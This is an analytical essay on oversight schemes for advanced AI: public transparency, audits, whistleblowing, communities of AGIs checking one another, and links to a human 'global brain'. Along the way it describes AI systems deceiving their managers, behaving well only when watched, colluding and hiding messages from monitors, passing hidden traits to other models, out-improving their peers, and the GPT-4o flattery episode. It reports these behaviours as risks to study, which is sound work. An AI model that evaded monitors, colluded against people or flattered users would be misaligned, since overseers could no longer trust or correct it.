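### Wearable cameras, two cities and a goldfish bowl

The word "sousveillance" comes from Steve Mann, an engineer at the University of Toronto who invented wearable computers for the purpose. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) derives it from the French for "below" and "to watch". In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras into shops and malls to see how the staff would react. Many large stores didn't want customers taking pictures, though Mann and colleagues had never seen a sign forbidding it. Mann and colleagues had little faith in privacy rules, because outside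 bodies would still control the information.

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, turned the idea into a political programme in *The Transparent Society* (1998). The book opens with two cities that have cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city and thought the cameras were coming anyway. According to IAPP's *How Do We Stop Big Brother?*, he challenged an audience to name one case in which an elite had let anyone take away its ability to look.

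Brin calls the remedy "reciprocal accountability". People are better at seeing other people's mistakes than their own, so a society does better when everyone can criticize everyone else. He thinks science, markets and democracy all work this way. In IEET's *Questions I am frequently asked about… (Part V)*, he argued that even privacy depends on openness, since people can catch a voyeur only if they can see what he is doing.

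Goertzel discussed sousveillance in *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone*, a 2009 essay for his *Cosmist Manifesto*. The title comes from an Isaac Asimov story in which an official curses the scientists who released a device that lets everyone spy on everyone. Goertzel used "sousveillance" more broadly than Mann, to describe a world where everyone can see everyone else. He argued that if the alternative is a "Chosen Few" who look into everyone else's lives, people should at least be able to watch them in return. He thought such a world might make people less self-deluded and more cooperative, but he worried about pressure to conform and left open whether it would be good overall.

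Brin's essay doesn't mention AGI projects. It is relevant to them because of a danger he calls "small kills all", in which technology lets a small group do enormous damage. Goertzel used much the same danger to argue for a Nanny. In a talk summarized in the Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin said that Chinese intellectuals use it to defend central control, on the grounds that nobody else would catch the group in time. He replied that centrally controlled societies are stable but stupid, and wanted transparency aimed upward at elites instead. His reply shows why a central watcher needs watching, but not that a crowd would find the small group.

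### How watchers might catch a rogue project

Brin has written that the methods free societies use to hold people accountable could be applied to AI "with almost trivial ease". Suppose, for example, that an AI company with a few hundred employees has let its newest model take over most of its own development, and the managers are hiding test results that suggest the model deceives them. Sousveillance would work only if the evidence were visible, someone looked at it and recognized the danger, and somebody could then stop the project.

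Outsiders could see the company's buildings and power lines, and perhaps its chip purchases, but these would look the same at a careful competitor with the same equipment. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need records of the training runs, the results of internal tests and logs of what the model had been doing inside the company. These are files, which the company can encrypt, delete or withhold from visitors, whereas a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses needs samples, special rooms and safety equipment that are hard to explain away.

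Goertzel and Pitt called monitoring AGI development "next to impossible" when arguing against a ban. The remark also counts against sousveillance, because a rogue project would try to evade those watchers too. They also feared that regulation might drive AGI work underground, where nobody could see the dangers developing. Compulsory openness might do the same, and the public would learn mainly about the honest projects that complied, which it had less reason to fear.

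They were probably too pessimistic about very large projects, which need conspicuous numbers of chips. A writer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog suggested that if people watched every gram of uranium, nobody would need to keep the plans for the atomic bomb secret, because no one could build a bomb unnoticed. Tracking chips might reveal large AGI projects in the same way, which would also make open AGI code less dangerous. But, as with an enforced halt, people who had located every large data center would still have to find out what each one was doing.

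In 2017 a conference at Asilomar in California produced a list of principles for AI, and Bill Hibbard responded that the list should include transparency about the "purpose and means" of advanced systems. Published code reveals some of the means but doesn't necessarily reveal the purpose, because the same methods can sell shoes or swing an election. Hibbard's main fear was political. He wrote that year that the twenty-first century would largely be about things that build mathematical models of human minds in order to understand and control them.

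A public statement of a system's purpose is useful even if the owner lies, because employees and investigators can compare it with what the system does. It helps less when the owner is honest but the system has acquired aims that nobody gave it, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky.

Even if the company in the example had to publish all its files, it isn't clear who would read them. Brin expects people to watch schemers eagerly and look away from everyone else. That is plausible for street cameras, but training logs are long and technical, and few people outside the industry could understand them. The company's own engineers are the most likely to monitor them. In a 2024 conversation with Goertzel on the Mindplex podcast, Brin cited whistleblower rewards as one of the incentives that already make people hold each other to account.

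Large projects are vulnerable to this kind of watching. If each of *n* employees who know the secret has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

or about 18 percent for 10 employees and 98 percent for 200. Like the earlier figures for reckless teams, these are only illustrative. They do suggest why a company with something to hide would tell as few people as possible. They also suggest that insiders will become a weaker safeguard as AI does more of the research, since fewer humans will know what is going on.

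Inspectors must then recognize the danger, and there is no agreed test for it. Even quite good inspectors would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one project in 1,000 is dangerous, and that inspectors flag a dangerous project 99 percent of the time and a safe one 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag about 51, of which 50 would be safe. Shutting down all 51 would give builders good reason to resist inspection, but if governments ignored most alarms, they might miss the dangerous project. Actual inspectors would probably do worse, because a capable machine could behave well whenever it expected to be watched. Brin told Goertzel that people can't keep up with AIs at handling masses of data, but that another AI probably could. This helps only if people have a reason to trust the second AI.

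Seeing the danger doesn't stop it either. Mann and colleagues' best-known example of sousveillance is the 1991 videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. The evidence was very clear, but the first jury convicted nobody. Two officers went to prison after a second trial in federal court. Both the video and a court with power over the police were important to that outcome.

A reader of Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance* (2011) asked who would enforce reciprocal accountability and saw a problem with each answer they considered. An organized minority can turn into a dictatorship if it becomes corrupt. If everyone has to act together, people may wait for someone else to go first, or they may become a mob.

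Brin suggested on Mindplex that AIs above a certain level should register an identity, which customers could check before doing business with them. An AI without one would get fewer resources. This could restrain a machine that needs customers, but the company in the example already has its chips and its money. Goertzel also pointed out that there is "no unified us" to impose such a boycott, because groups of humans are trying to kill each other. Any remedy also takes time, so in a hard takeoff the watchers could have perfect evidence and still act too late.

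The methods may transfer to AI, but not trivially. Sousveillance looks most useful against a large, slow-moving project under a government willing to act on what people find. It is much less useful against a small, secret group, which is the danger that made universal watching seem attractive.

### Whether mutual watching favours the strong

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) rejected the idea that mutual disclosure is fair, arguing that it "fails utterly" when the two sides have unequal power to begin with. If two people of equal power learn each other's secrets, both lose privacy but neither gains an advantage. In an example that Boing Boing (2008) reprinted, a police officer who demands your identification can use it to search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification gives you nothing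 comparable.

Brin answered in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) that police officers kept arresting citizens who had recorded them, and that judges kept throwing out the arrests. He also noted that Schneier ended his essay by praising sousveillance. Their positions were closer than they appeared, since Schneier objected to treating disclosure by the weak and the strong as an equal exchange, and Brin mostly wanted to force disclosure on the strong.

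Brin's reply depends, though, on a third party that is stronger than both sides and fairly impartial. A citizen with a phone can stand up to a police officer because such a party exists. An AGI company might not face one, especially if its own government wanted the technology. Unequal power also affects what people can learn from the same data. If everybody's lives and files were open, a company with the best AI could search all of them at once, while a citizen could read a few pages about the company. Full mutual transparency would then help the strongest project most, which is a good reason to open the powerful projects to inspection without opening everyone else's lives to them.

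Supporters of universal watching took its other drawbacks seriously. In his 2011 interview with Brin, which Futurismic excerpted, Goertzel imagined societies where endless spying had become the culture, or where companies forced employees to watch one another all the time. Brin agreed that it was smart to ask whether the remedy might do more harm than the original problem. In his Foresight talk, he worried that once people had dealt with Big Brother, 51 percent of them might openly vote to suppress the other 49. His solution is a culture that dislikes nosiness more than anything else, so that people turn against snoops and leave eccentrics alone. The Practical Ethics writer also hoped for more tolerance, but said any such cultural change would be hard to achieve.

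A society needn't accept all these drawbacks to inspect AGI projects. It could put cameras in the boardrooms of a few large companies, as the Practical Ethics writer proposed for business generally, but not in bedrooms. How widely it must inspect depends on how small a dangerous project can be. As long as only companies with huge data centers can build the most capable models, narrow inspection may be enough. If a few people with ordinary computers could ever do it, the watchers would have to look almost everywhere, and sousveillance would become nearly as intrusive as a Nanny.

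### What outsiders can see in 2026

In Brin's second city, anyone could look through any camera. In 2026, AI companies mostly decide what the public sees, while officials and invited specialists see somewhat more.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is the clearest example of a public right to know. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes their control. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act forbids materially false statements about these risks. It also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency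 office.

This gives outsiders a written promise they can hold a company to, which is part of what Hibbard wanted. But the company writes the documents and can black out trade secrets and security details. It sends its risk assessments for internally used models to the state, not to the public, so the company in the earlier example could leave its neighbours uninformed for quite a while. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a business of that size. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but again to officials.

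When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it far more access than the public gets. METR could read the model's reasoning and received background information about the model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication because of the sensitive information involved. Such inspection is valuable, and the evaluators know what to look for, but they need the company's permission, and a company with something to hide can refuse.

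Compulsory audits would take that choice away. The law already requires many companies to have their accounts audited. Those auditors have a reason to go easy on the companies that pay them, but they can lose their licences if they do. An AI audit would be inspection from below only if the public could read the findings and the auditor could safely displease the client.

Employees are the closest existing thing to sousveillance, since they watch their bosses from below. In May 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity if they didn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

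California's act grants some of this. It protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act's list of recipients doesn't include journalists, the public or an outside evaluator such as METR.

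That last omission could matter a lot. A researcher at the company in the earlier example might tell an outside evaluator about the hidden test results, and the managers might then dismiss the researcher for mishandling sensitive information.

Even an honest company has good reason for such rules, because a careless disclosure could help thieves or rivals. But an evaluator relies heavily on what a company's staff are willing to explain, and the rules let that company decide which conversations with the evaluator are acceptable. After a dismissal like this one, other employees would probably tell the evaluator less than the rules allow.

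## A community of AGIs that keep one another in check

Brin suggested to Goertzel that people may not be able to keep up with an advanced AI but another AI could, in which case AIs might do most of the watching. The seventh of Goertzel and Pitt's nine ways to bias AGI toward friendliness was to create a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics, so that if one started to go wrong, the others could correct it. People wouldn't have to prove any single machine safe, provided that most of the machines were good most of the time.

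Goertzel and Pitt credited the idea to Omohundro, who had presented it to a Bay Area AI group in February 2009.

### Omohundro's social contract

Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, assumed the world would come to contain a mixture of humans, AIs and hybrids, only some of them designed to cooperate. He wanted them to live under social contracts enforced by the participants. A good contract would preserve human rights and property rights, and survive malicious members, accidental runaways, collusion and deception.

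Omohundro's simplest example was the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Nobody gains by breaking it alone, so it largely enforces itself, and Sweden could change sides in 1967 only because everyone switched together. People can gain by breaking other rules, so those need enforcement. Bodies have immune systems to deal with cancer, and societies have police and courts to deal with criminals. Omohundro wanted groups of AIs to enforce a shared contract, punish members who refused to help, and limit how powerful any one member could become.

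Punishing those who refuse to punish makes a social contract stable, whether or not it is good. Omohundro noted that some contracts go against the preferences of every member. If each member expects the others to punish disobedience, they may all keep enforcing a rule that none of them wants.

Omohundro thought powerful AIs might accept such a contract because conflict would use up resources on both sides. Two superintelligences in conflict would each make themselves as complicated as possible, so that the other had to waste resources on sensing and predicting them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it gave both sides a reason to make peace. He also argued that posing a hard problem is easier than solving one, assuming that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, so some weaker entities might be able to survive alongside stronger ones.

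Goertzel and Pitt left this last claim out and described Omohundro's argument as applying to "roughly equally powerful" agents. Their version is more cautious and probably wiser. A hard puzzle can protect a secret, as encryption does, but a bulldozer can flatten a house without solving any puzzle. Omohundro himself asks in his slides whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins. But if the balance works only between rough equals, it doesn't protect humans, who would be much weaker than any member, and our safety would depend on the ethics that the members share.

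Omohundro relied on proof more than Goertzel and Pitt did. He wanted systems with provable limits, and monitors that provably see only what the contract allows. Such proofs are less ambitious than a proof of friendliness, because they concern particular restrictions and don't require a definition of human benefit. However, he expected people to need AIs to design the whole arrangement, and added, "But we must trust the design AIs!" Somebody would therefore have to build at least one trustworthy AI before the community existed.

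### Reading another machine's mind

AGIs in the community can correct one another only when they can detect a problem, so Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs that could easily inspect and understand much of each other's minds. Their ideal was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary. One copy of Cyc could follow another's reasoning fairly easily because both use the same terms. If a copy concluded that it should deceive its operators, the others could find that conclusion written out.

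Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that most AGI researchers doubted a fully explicit system could become an advanced AGI on affordable computers. Their own OpenCog combined logical statements with parts that worked more like a neural network. Two copies of OpenCog would learn different concepts from different experiences, and some of these might have no short equivalent in any shared language. The design included a mechanism called Psynese for translating one copy's thoughts into another's mental language, but nobody had built it by 2012.

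Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Even if they run identical code, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so they in effect think in different languages. They could begin a common language by working out that both concepts refer to the same apple, but this would be far harder for AIs with different designs. Yudkowsky allowed that similar AIs built specifically to exchange thoughts might be an exception, which is close to what Goertzel and Pitt had in mind.

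Today's leading models can exchange ordinary text, so they have a common language of a sort. But they store what they know in billions of unlabelled numbers, which researchers can only partly interpret. One model can read another's written reasoning, although that reasoning may leave out what drives the other model's behaviour, so a dishonest model can still appear trustworthy.

### What BitTorrent and Bitcoin can teach

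Goertzel and Pitt also considered running OpenCog across many volunteers' computers, where someone might feed it knowledge intended to corrupt it. They compared this with BitTorrent and Bitcoin, two networks that keep working as long as most of their nodes follow the original design. BitTorrent programs, which share files, have guards against "leechers" who download without contributing, and Bitcoin keeps a record of payments without a central bank. Goertzel and Pitt thought that in a huge network, any one individual would have an extremely small chance of taking over enough of it.

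Bitcoin's founding paper, which Satoshi Nakamoto published in 2008, shows how this protection works. Bitcoin adds payments to its record in batches called blocks. Suppose that an attacker controls a share *q* of the network's computing power and tries to replace the honest record with a false one that is *z* blocks behind. If *q* is less than half, the chance that the attacker ever catches up is

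(*q* / (1 − *q*))ᶻ.

An attacker who is six blocks behind and has 10 percent of the computing power has about 1 chance in 530,000 of ever catching up. With 40 percent of the power, the chance is about 9 percent, and with half or more, the attacker is certain to catch up eventually.

The protection is excellent for a while and then disappears. It depends on computing power rather than the number of participants, so an AGI that multiplies its own computing power moves closer to the point where the protection disappears, without having to recruit others.

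Bitcoin's computers also have a much easier task, because they check facts with definite answers, such as whether someone has already spent a coin. AGIs would have to judge whether another member's plan was unethical, and honest members might disagree. A community that tolerated little deviation might suppress a member that had noticed a moral mistake the others were making, while one that tolerated a lot could let a dangerous member drift a long way before anyone intervened.

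### Whether one member can outrun the others

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a society of AGIs gives no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change, because the others would be powerless. As a partial reply, they suggested that a lone member of a largely homogeneous community would struggle to seize the resources the others need to fight back.

This is a reasonable answer to theft, because the victims would probably notice it. It does less to stop a member that improves its software on the computers it already has, or that buys more computers from outside the community.

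Suppose one of nine equally powerful systems begins to improve while the rest stand still. After its power has doubled three times, it matches the other eight combined. If each doubling takes a year, the others have three years to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out, but if each takes a week, they have only three weeks. A bigger community adds little time, because the number of doublings needed grows only with the logarithm of its size. In a community of 1,001 systems, the improving system needs about ten doublings to match the rest combined.

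In practice the others would be improving as well. If the defector doubles its power every *D* months and each of the others every *R* months, with *D* smaller than *R*, it matches them after

*t* = 3 / (1/*D* − 1/*R*)

months. A defector that doubles every month, against others that double every two months, needs six months. If the others double every 1.1 months, it needs 33. If they keep pace exactly, it never catches up. (Power doesn't really add up like this, since eight mediocre chess players can't combine into a grandmaster, but the sum shows what matters.) A community has much more time if improvements spread quickly among its members.

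Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to undergo a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his estimate that it would take weeks or hours. He thought improvements would mostly stay with the AI that made them, because changing your own code is much easier than adapting the change for a machine with a different design. AIs that could trade such changes would already understand AI well enough to improve themselves, so the takeoff might come before the trade. He also warned against counting on time to react, using the example of a mass of plutonium slightly past the critical point, where neutron output can double in a tenth of a second.

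Hanson replied that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to outpacing the rest of the industry.

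Hanson listed several things that keep a leader's advantage small, including leaks, shared standards and suppliers who profit from the winner's success. Rival projects could also buy shares in each other, so that they would mind losing less. He expected AI to begin with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on common standards, after which projects working alone would fall behind.

The leading developers have so far stayed fairly close together, as Hanson expected. Several companies have models of similar ability, and open-weight models follow within months. Hanson was less accurate about how the models would work. He admired Cyc and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. Language models are much closer to that approach than to Cyc, but they learn from human writing, and Hanson did say that an AI would have to inherit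 a great deal of human knowledge.

This record is only moderately reassuring, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about AIs that improve themselves, and AIs have only recently begun to do a large share of AI research. Hanson's doubts also apply less well to a community of equals. In a passage from his 2016 book, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), the typical local explosion begins with one AI and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. It is hard to see how something so small could overtake the world, but a member of the nine starts with a ninth of the community's power and needs only three doublings to match the current combined power of the other eight.

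### A flaw in every member

A community can also fail because too many of its members are bad from the start. Suppose that each of the nine systems has an independent 10 percent chance of bad values, and that the community fails if five or more are bad. The chance of exactly *k* bad systems is

C(9, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems from nine. Adding up the cases from five to nine gives about 0.09 percent, which is far better than the 10 percent risk from a single system. There is still a 61 percent chance that at least one member is bad, so the community should expect to have some correcting to do.

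Now add a 5 percent chance of a flaw that all nine share. The chance of a bad majority becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0009,

or about 5.1 percent, more than 50 times as high. Extra members barely reduce this figure, because they would have the same flaw. The community is still safer than one system exposed to both risks, which would go bad 14.5 percent of the time. But nearly all of the danger that remains comes from the shared flaw, which the members can't correct in one another. If a few members did escape it, the majority might treat them as the deviants and "correct" them.

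Goertzel and Pitt's design makes a shared flaw more likely. They wanted the members to have similar ethics and to be able to read one another's minds easily, and the simplest way to get both is to copy one system and teach the copies in much the same way. If designers build the members differently to avoid shared mistakes, the members will find it harder to understand one another.

Recent measurements suggest that even models from different companies are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four possible answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors,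 even when their designs and makers differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Models judging other models' answers favoured those similar to themselves. Both studies measured mistakes on tests, which may be a poor guide to shared values. But the members of a community would have to judge one another, and a bias towards similar systems would make them worse at it.

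A flaw might also spread after the members are built. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, though the lists never mentioned owls and an inspector reading them would have found nothing wrong. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same or a closely related starting point, so a community of near-identical AGIs that learn from each other would be the most exposed.

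### Rivalry between the members

More varied members would share fewer flaws, but they might also have separate interests and compete. That possibility is awkward for Goertzel. In a March 2012 discussion with Muehlhauser, a month after the nine ways appeared, he rejected Omohundro's basic AI drives as a general prediction but accepted that the argument "would seem to hold up" for a population of distinct AIs competing for resources. He doubted that the future would look like that, but his own proposal with Pitt was for a population of distinct AIs, all of which would need hardware and electricity.

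He could fairly answer that members of a mutually supportive community needn't compete. This is true if there is plenty for everyone, but under scarcity only the members' ethics would stop them from competing, and the scarcity would also put those ethics under pressure.

When Muehlhauser and Goertzel resumed their discussion in April, Muehlhauser agreed that a population of competing AGIs was unlikely, but said the drives had never depended on one. That seems right, since Omohundro's chess-playing robot had no competitors. But competition can strengthen the drives, because people will tend to copy and keep the systems that win. The community would then have something like the natural selection that Goertzel thought the argument required.

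The owners of the AIs may also be competing. The blogger xuenay (2016) pointed out that Bostrom's worry about close rivals then applies, and no group can easily pause for safety work. So the rough equality that lets members restrain a defector also makes it harder for any of them to be careful.

Goertzel preferred to imagine a "mindplex", a network of minds with less individuality than human minds but not completely merged. It would be aware of itself both as a group and as individuals. Such minds would have less reason to compete, but sharing so many of their thoughts would also make them worse at checking one another. At the extreme, the community would become a single AGI with several parts.

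Goertzel and Pitt had considered the possibility that the members of such a community might be parts of one mind. They replied that the idea of a community still had some substance if the members consistently presented themselves to humans and other software as separate entities. That may affect how people deal with them, but the same mistake can still affect all the parts of one mind.

### Cooperation against people

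AGIs that get along well might cooperate at humanity's expense. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs shared their improvements with each other, humans couldn't benefit in the same way, because nobody can upgrade a biological brain like a program. A machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person has little reason to spend the equivalent of a year explaining an idea to someone whose answer will be slow and probably wrong.

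Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that superintelligences that can reason about each other's code could make agreements and trust each other to keep them. Humans can't reason reliably about such code, so they couldn't take part. In a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, he thought the twenty would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans.

Goertzel and Pitt's proposal is especially vulnerable to this argument because it depends on mutual inspection. AGIs that can read each other's minds can catch a member that plans to harm people, but they can just as easily catch one that plans to warn people about an agreement among the AGIs. The arrangement enforces whatever values most members hold, so somebody still has to give most of them good values.

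K. Eric Drexler was more hopeful, arguing in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people could make collusion difficult by using AI systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles, and by limiting how they communicate. A conspiracy among many such systems is fragile because one of them could expose it. This seems plausible for systems that do separate, limited jobs for human users. But such an arrangement is nearly the opposite of a close community of like-minded AGIs, so a builder who follows Drexler's advice gives up much of what Goertzel and Pitt wanted.

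Experiments show that language models can collude to some degree. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had models run competing firms in a simulated market. The models tended to divide up the products so that each could dominate part of the market, though nobody had told them to collude. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, tested whether models could hide messages to each other in innocent-looking text. Most did poorly, but GPT-4 was clearly better than the others. Newer models are presumably more capable.

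People can also test whether an AI monitor is honest. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023), in *AI Control*, had one copy of GPT-4 check code that another copy had written. The monitor might deliberately let the other copy's sabotage through, so they mixed in code with faults that people had planted. If the monitor can't tell the planted faults from the other copy's, it can't let the sabotage through without sometimes passing a planted fault, which would reveal the collusion. This is a practical version of what Omohundro called "watching the watchers", and it works as long as people can produce convincing fakes. That will become harder as the machines get better at recognizing human work.

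### Rules for groups of agents

Goertzel and Pitt mainly worried about one bad member in a good community. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider range of problems. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to. The paper also identifies seven factors that make such failures more likely. One is the kind of selection pressure that worried Goertzel. Another is emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.

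Emergent agency is hard to detect for a community that relies on inspecting individuals, because there may be nothing wrong with any of them. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a similar point from Bisconti and colleagues, that each agent can obey its own rules while the group colludes or fails together. This can happen even among the agents responsible for oversight.

Human institutions have long experience with collusion, and Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) looked for methods that might transfer to AI. According to *Institutional AI*, they considered sanctions, audits, changes to market design, and leniency for colluders who report the others. To break up cartels, competition authorities offer a lighter penalty to a firm that confesses. An AGI might accept a similar offer if it wanted something that people could give it.

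Idowu and colleagues also found several difficulties. It may be hard to tell which agent caused a joint result. An AI that can copy or rename itself may escape punishment more easily than a company director can. Agents may learn to get around whatever rules people adopt. And harmful collusion can look much like the helpful cooperation the community exists to provide.

Tomašev and colleagues developed a fuller plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argued that general intelligence might appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills before any single system has it. If so, people will need ways to make groups of AIs safe whether or not they choose Goertzel and Pitt's approach. Tomašev and colleagues proposed putting the agents in controlled "sandbox" economies, partly or wholly closed off from the real one. Market rules would govern what the agents do for each other,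 and the agents would build reputations and leave records for auditors.

This plan relies less on the agents' good character than the 2012 version did, because people set the rules and can close the market. Developers can also try it now, with agents much weaker than the AGIs that Goertzel and Pitt imagined. But the more valuable the agents' work becomes, the more their owners will want to connect them to the real economy, where nobody can simply stop the experiment.

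## Linking AGI to the global brain

A community of AGIs could get along with each other and still ignore people. Goertzel and Pitt's fifth way was to link AGI tightly to the global brain of humans, computers and networks, in order to keep people involved. Their sixth way was to improve the human part of that system so that people with opposed views could agree on the values to give a machine.

### How a network could think

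In *The Global Superorganism*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2007) compares global society to an organism and the computer network to its nervous system. This system's intelligence comes from the way information flows between people, so it can become intelligent without anyone building a thinking machine. Software can improve this flow in several steps.

The first step is learning. Brain cells that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected, and software could similarly strengthen the link between two web pages when many readers go from one to the other, and weaken links that nobody uses. To "think" about a problem, a program would start from the most relevant pages and follow the strongest links outward. In a prototype, starting from the words "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office". To make a decision, software would rank the options, much as Google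 ranks a page by how many well-regarded pages link to it, and might then act on the best one. For example, if someone merely thought about going home, a cab might already be on its way and paid for.

Heylighen expected most of these developments within 10 to 20 years, so by 2027 at the latest. Recommendation systems and phone apps now do a fair part of what he described, though people still have to request the cab themselves. He also predicted a global consensus about values, but there is little sign of one.

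Goertzel (2001) gave AI a much bigger role. *Creating Internet Intelligence* set out a plan for AI systems that would deliberately guide the intelligence of the whole network. He expected an Internet mind that would at first be separate from people and later merge with them. Reschke, reviewing the book for a journal of social simulation, liked it but thought it neglected evolution, which could affect what happens when many adaptive programs interact. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Goertzel predicted that the global brain would lead to "the obsolescence of the human race as we know it". He wasn't proposing a safety measure in 2001, but his prediction shows that merging with machines needn't preserve what most people would want to protect.

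### Two claims that are easy to confuse

One claim about the global brain is that intelligence will grow mainly through the human network rather than in a standalone machine. Another is that an AGI integrated into the network will be safer than one outside it. Either could be true without the other. The network might be the main source of new intelligence and still be dangerous, or a connection to people might make an AGI safer at first even if it later surpasses them.

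In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, Heylighen argued that superhuman intelligence can't develop in a closed system because intelligence depends on rich contact with the outside world. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a self-organizing network of humans, computers and other technologies. In an interview with Goertzel for H+ Magazine, he added that an AGI without the mass of human data on the Internet couldn't solve many real-life problems.

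Goertzel and Pitt respected the global brain but expected self-improving AGIs to eventually become vastly more intelligent than any system with humans as a significant part. They hoped that linking AGIs to the global brain would help in the early stages. Goertzel told Heylighen that some AGIs would use the global brain as a platform for learning and then leave "the whole human domain behind".

Today's language models support part of each view. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text that people put online, so Heylighen was right about the value of human data, and both men were right to expect that AI would learn much from the network. But a finished model can run in one data center without further contact with the people who wrote the text. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, which reduces the need for human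 examples.

Bostrom's view of networks and organizations in *Superintelligence* (2014) is closer to Goertzel's. He included them among five possible paths to superintelligence, and *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, notes that they are already improving gradually. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* draws arrows from this path to AI and brain emulation, because better networks help people develop both. The human network may therefore matter most because it helps people invent the machine that overtakes it. Bostrom also thought it conceivable that a web-based system lacking only one essential ingredient could "blaze up with superintelligence" when someone added it.

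Bostrom pointed out that a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily wiser or better off. So even if Heylighen is right about how intelligence will grow, the claim about safety needs its own argument. Hughes suggested one in 2007, when he proposed keeping human brains in the control mechanism of any information systems people create. This would help if those people could understand what the system was doing and stop it. Goertzel and Pitt relied more on what an AGI could learn from a large and varied public.

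### Ethical lessons from a crowd

Goertzel and Pitt also suggested that an AGI could control many of the game characters that players would teach at once. It would then get ethical feedback from a wide variety of people and depend less on the prejudices of a few programmers. They suggested giving more weight to people whom others accept socially, which the system might estimate from how often other players came back to talk to them. But that measures popularity, so a group of friends who enjoy cruelty could score very well.

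Microsoft had a similar problem in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to make racist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Having more users doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because ordinary users may reward the wrong behaviour without meaning any harm. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI concluded that the ratings had weakened another training signal that had kept flattery in check.

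Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to gather values from Wikipedia, social media and direct questions, and use them to set an AGI's top-level goals. They cited the New Zealand police, who in 2007 let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki. Developers of language models have since done something cruder on a far larger scale by training them on general Internet text. The models learn a great deal about human values from it, along with everything else people write.

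The text about AI in a model's training data seems to affect its behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 percent to 9 percent. This supports the idea that early training text shapes a model's behavior, but the researchers generated the helpful documents by machine and added them deliberately. The result is better evidence for choosing training text carefully than for connecting an AI to the whole network.

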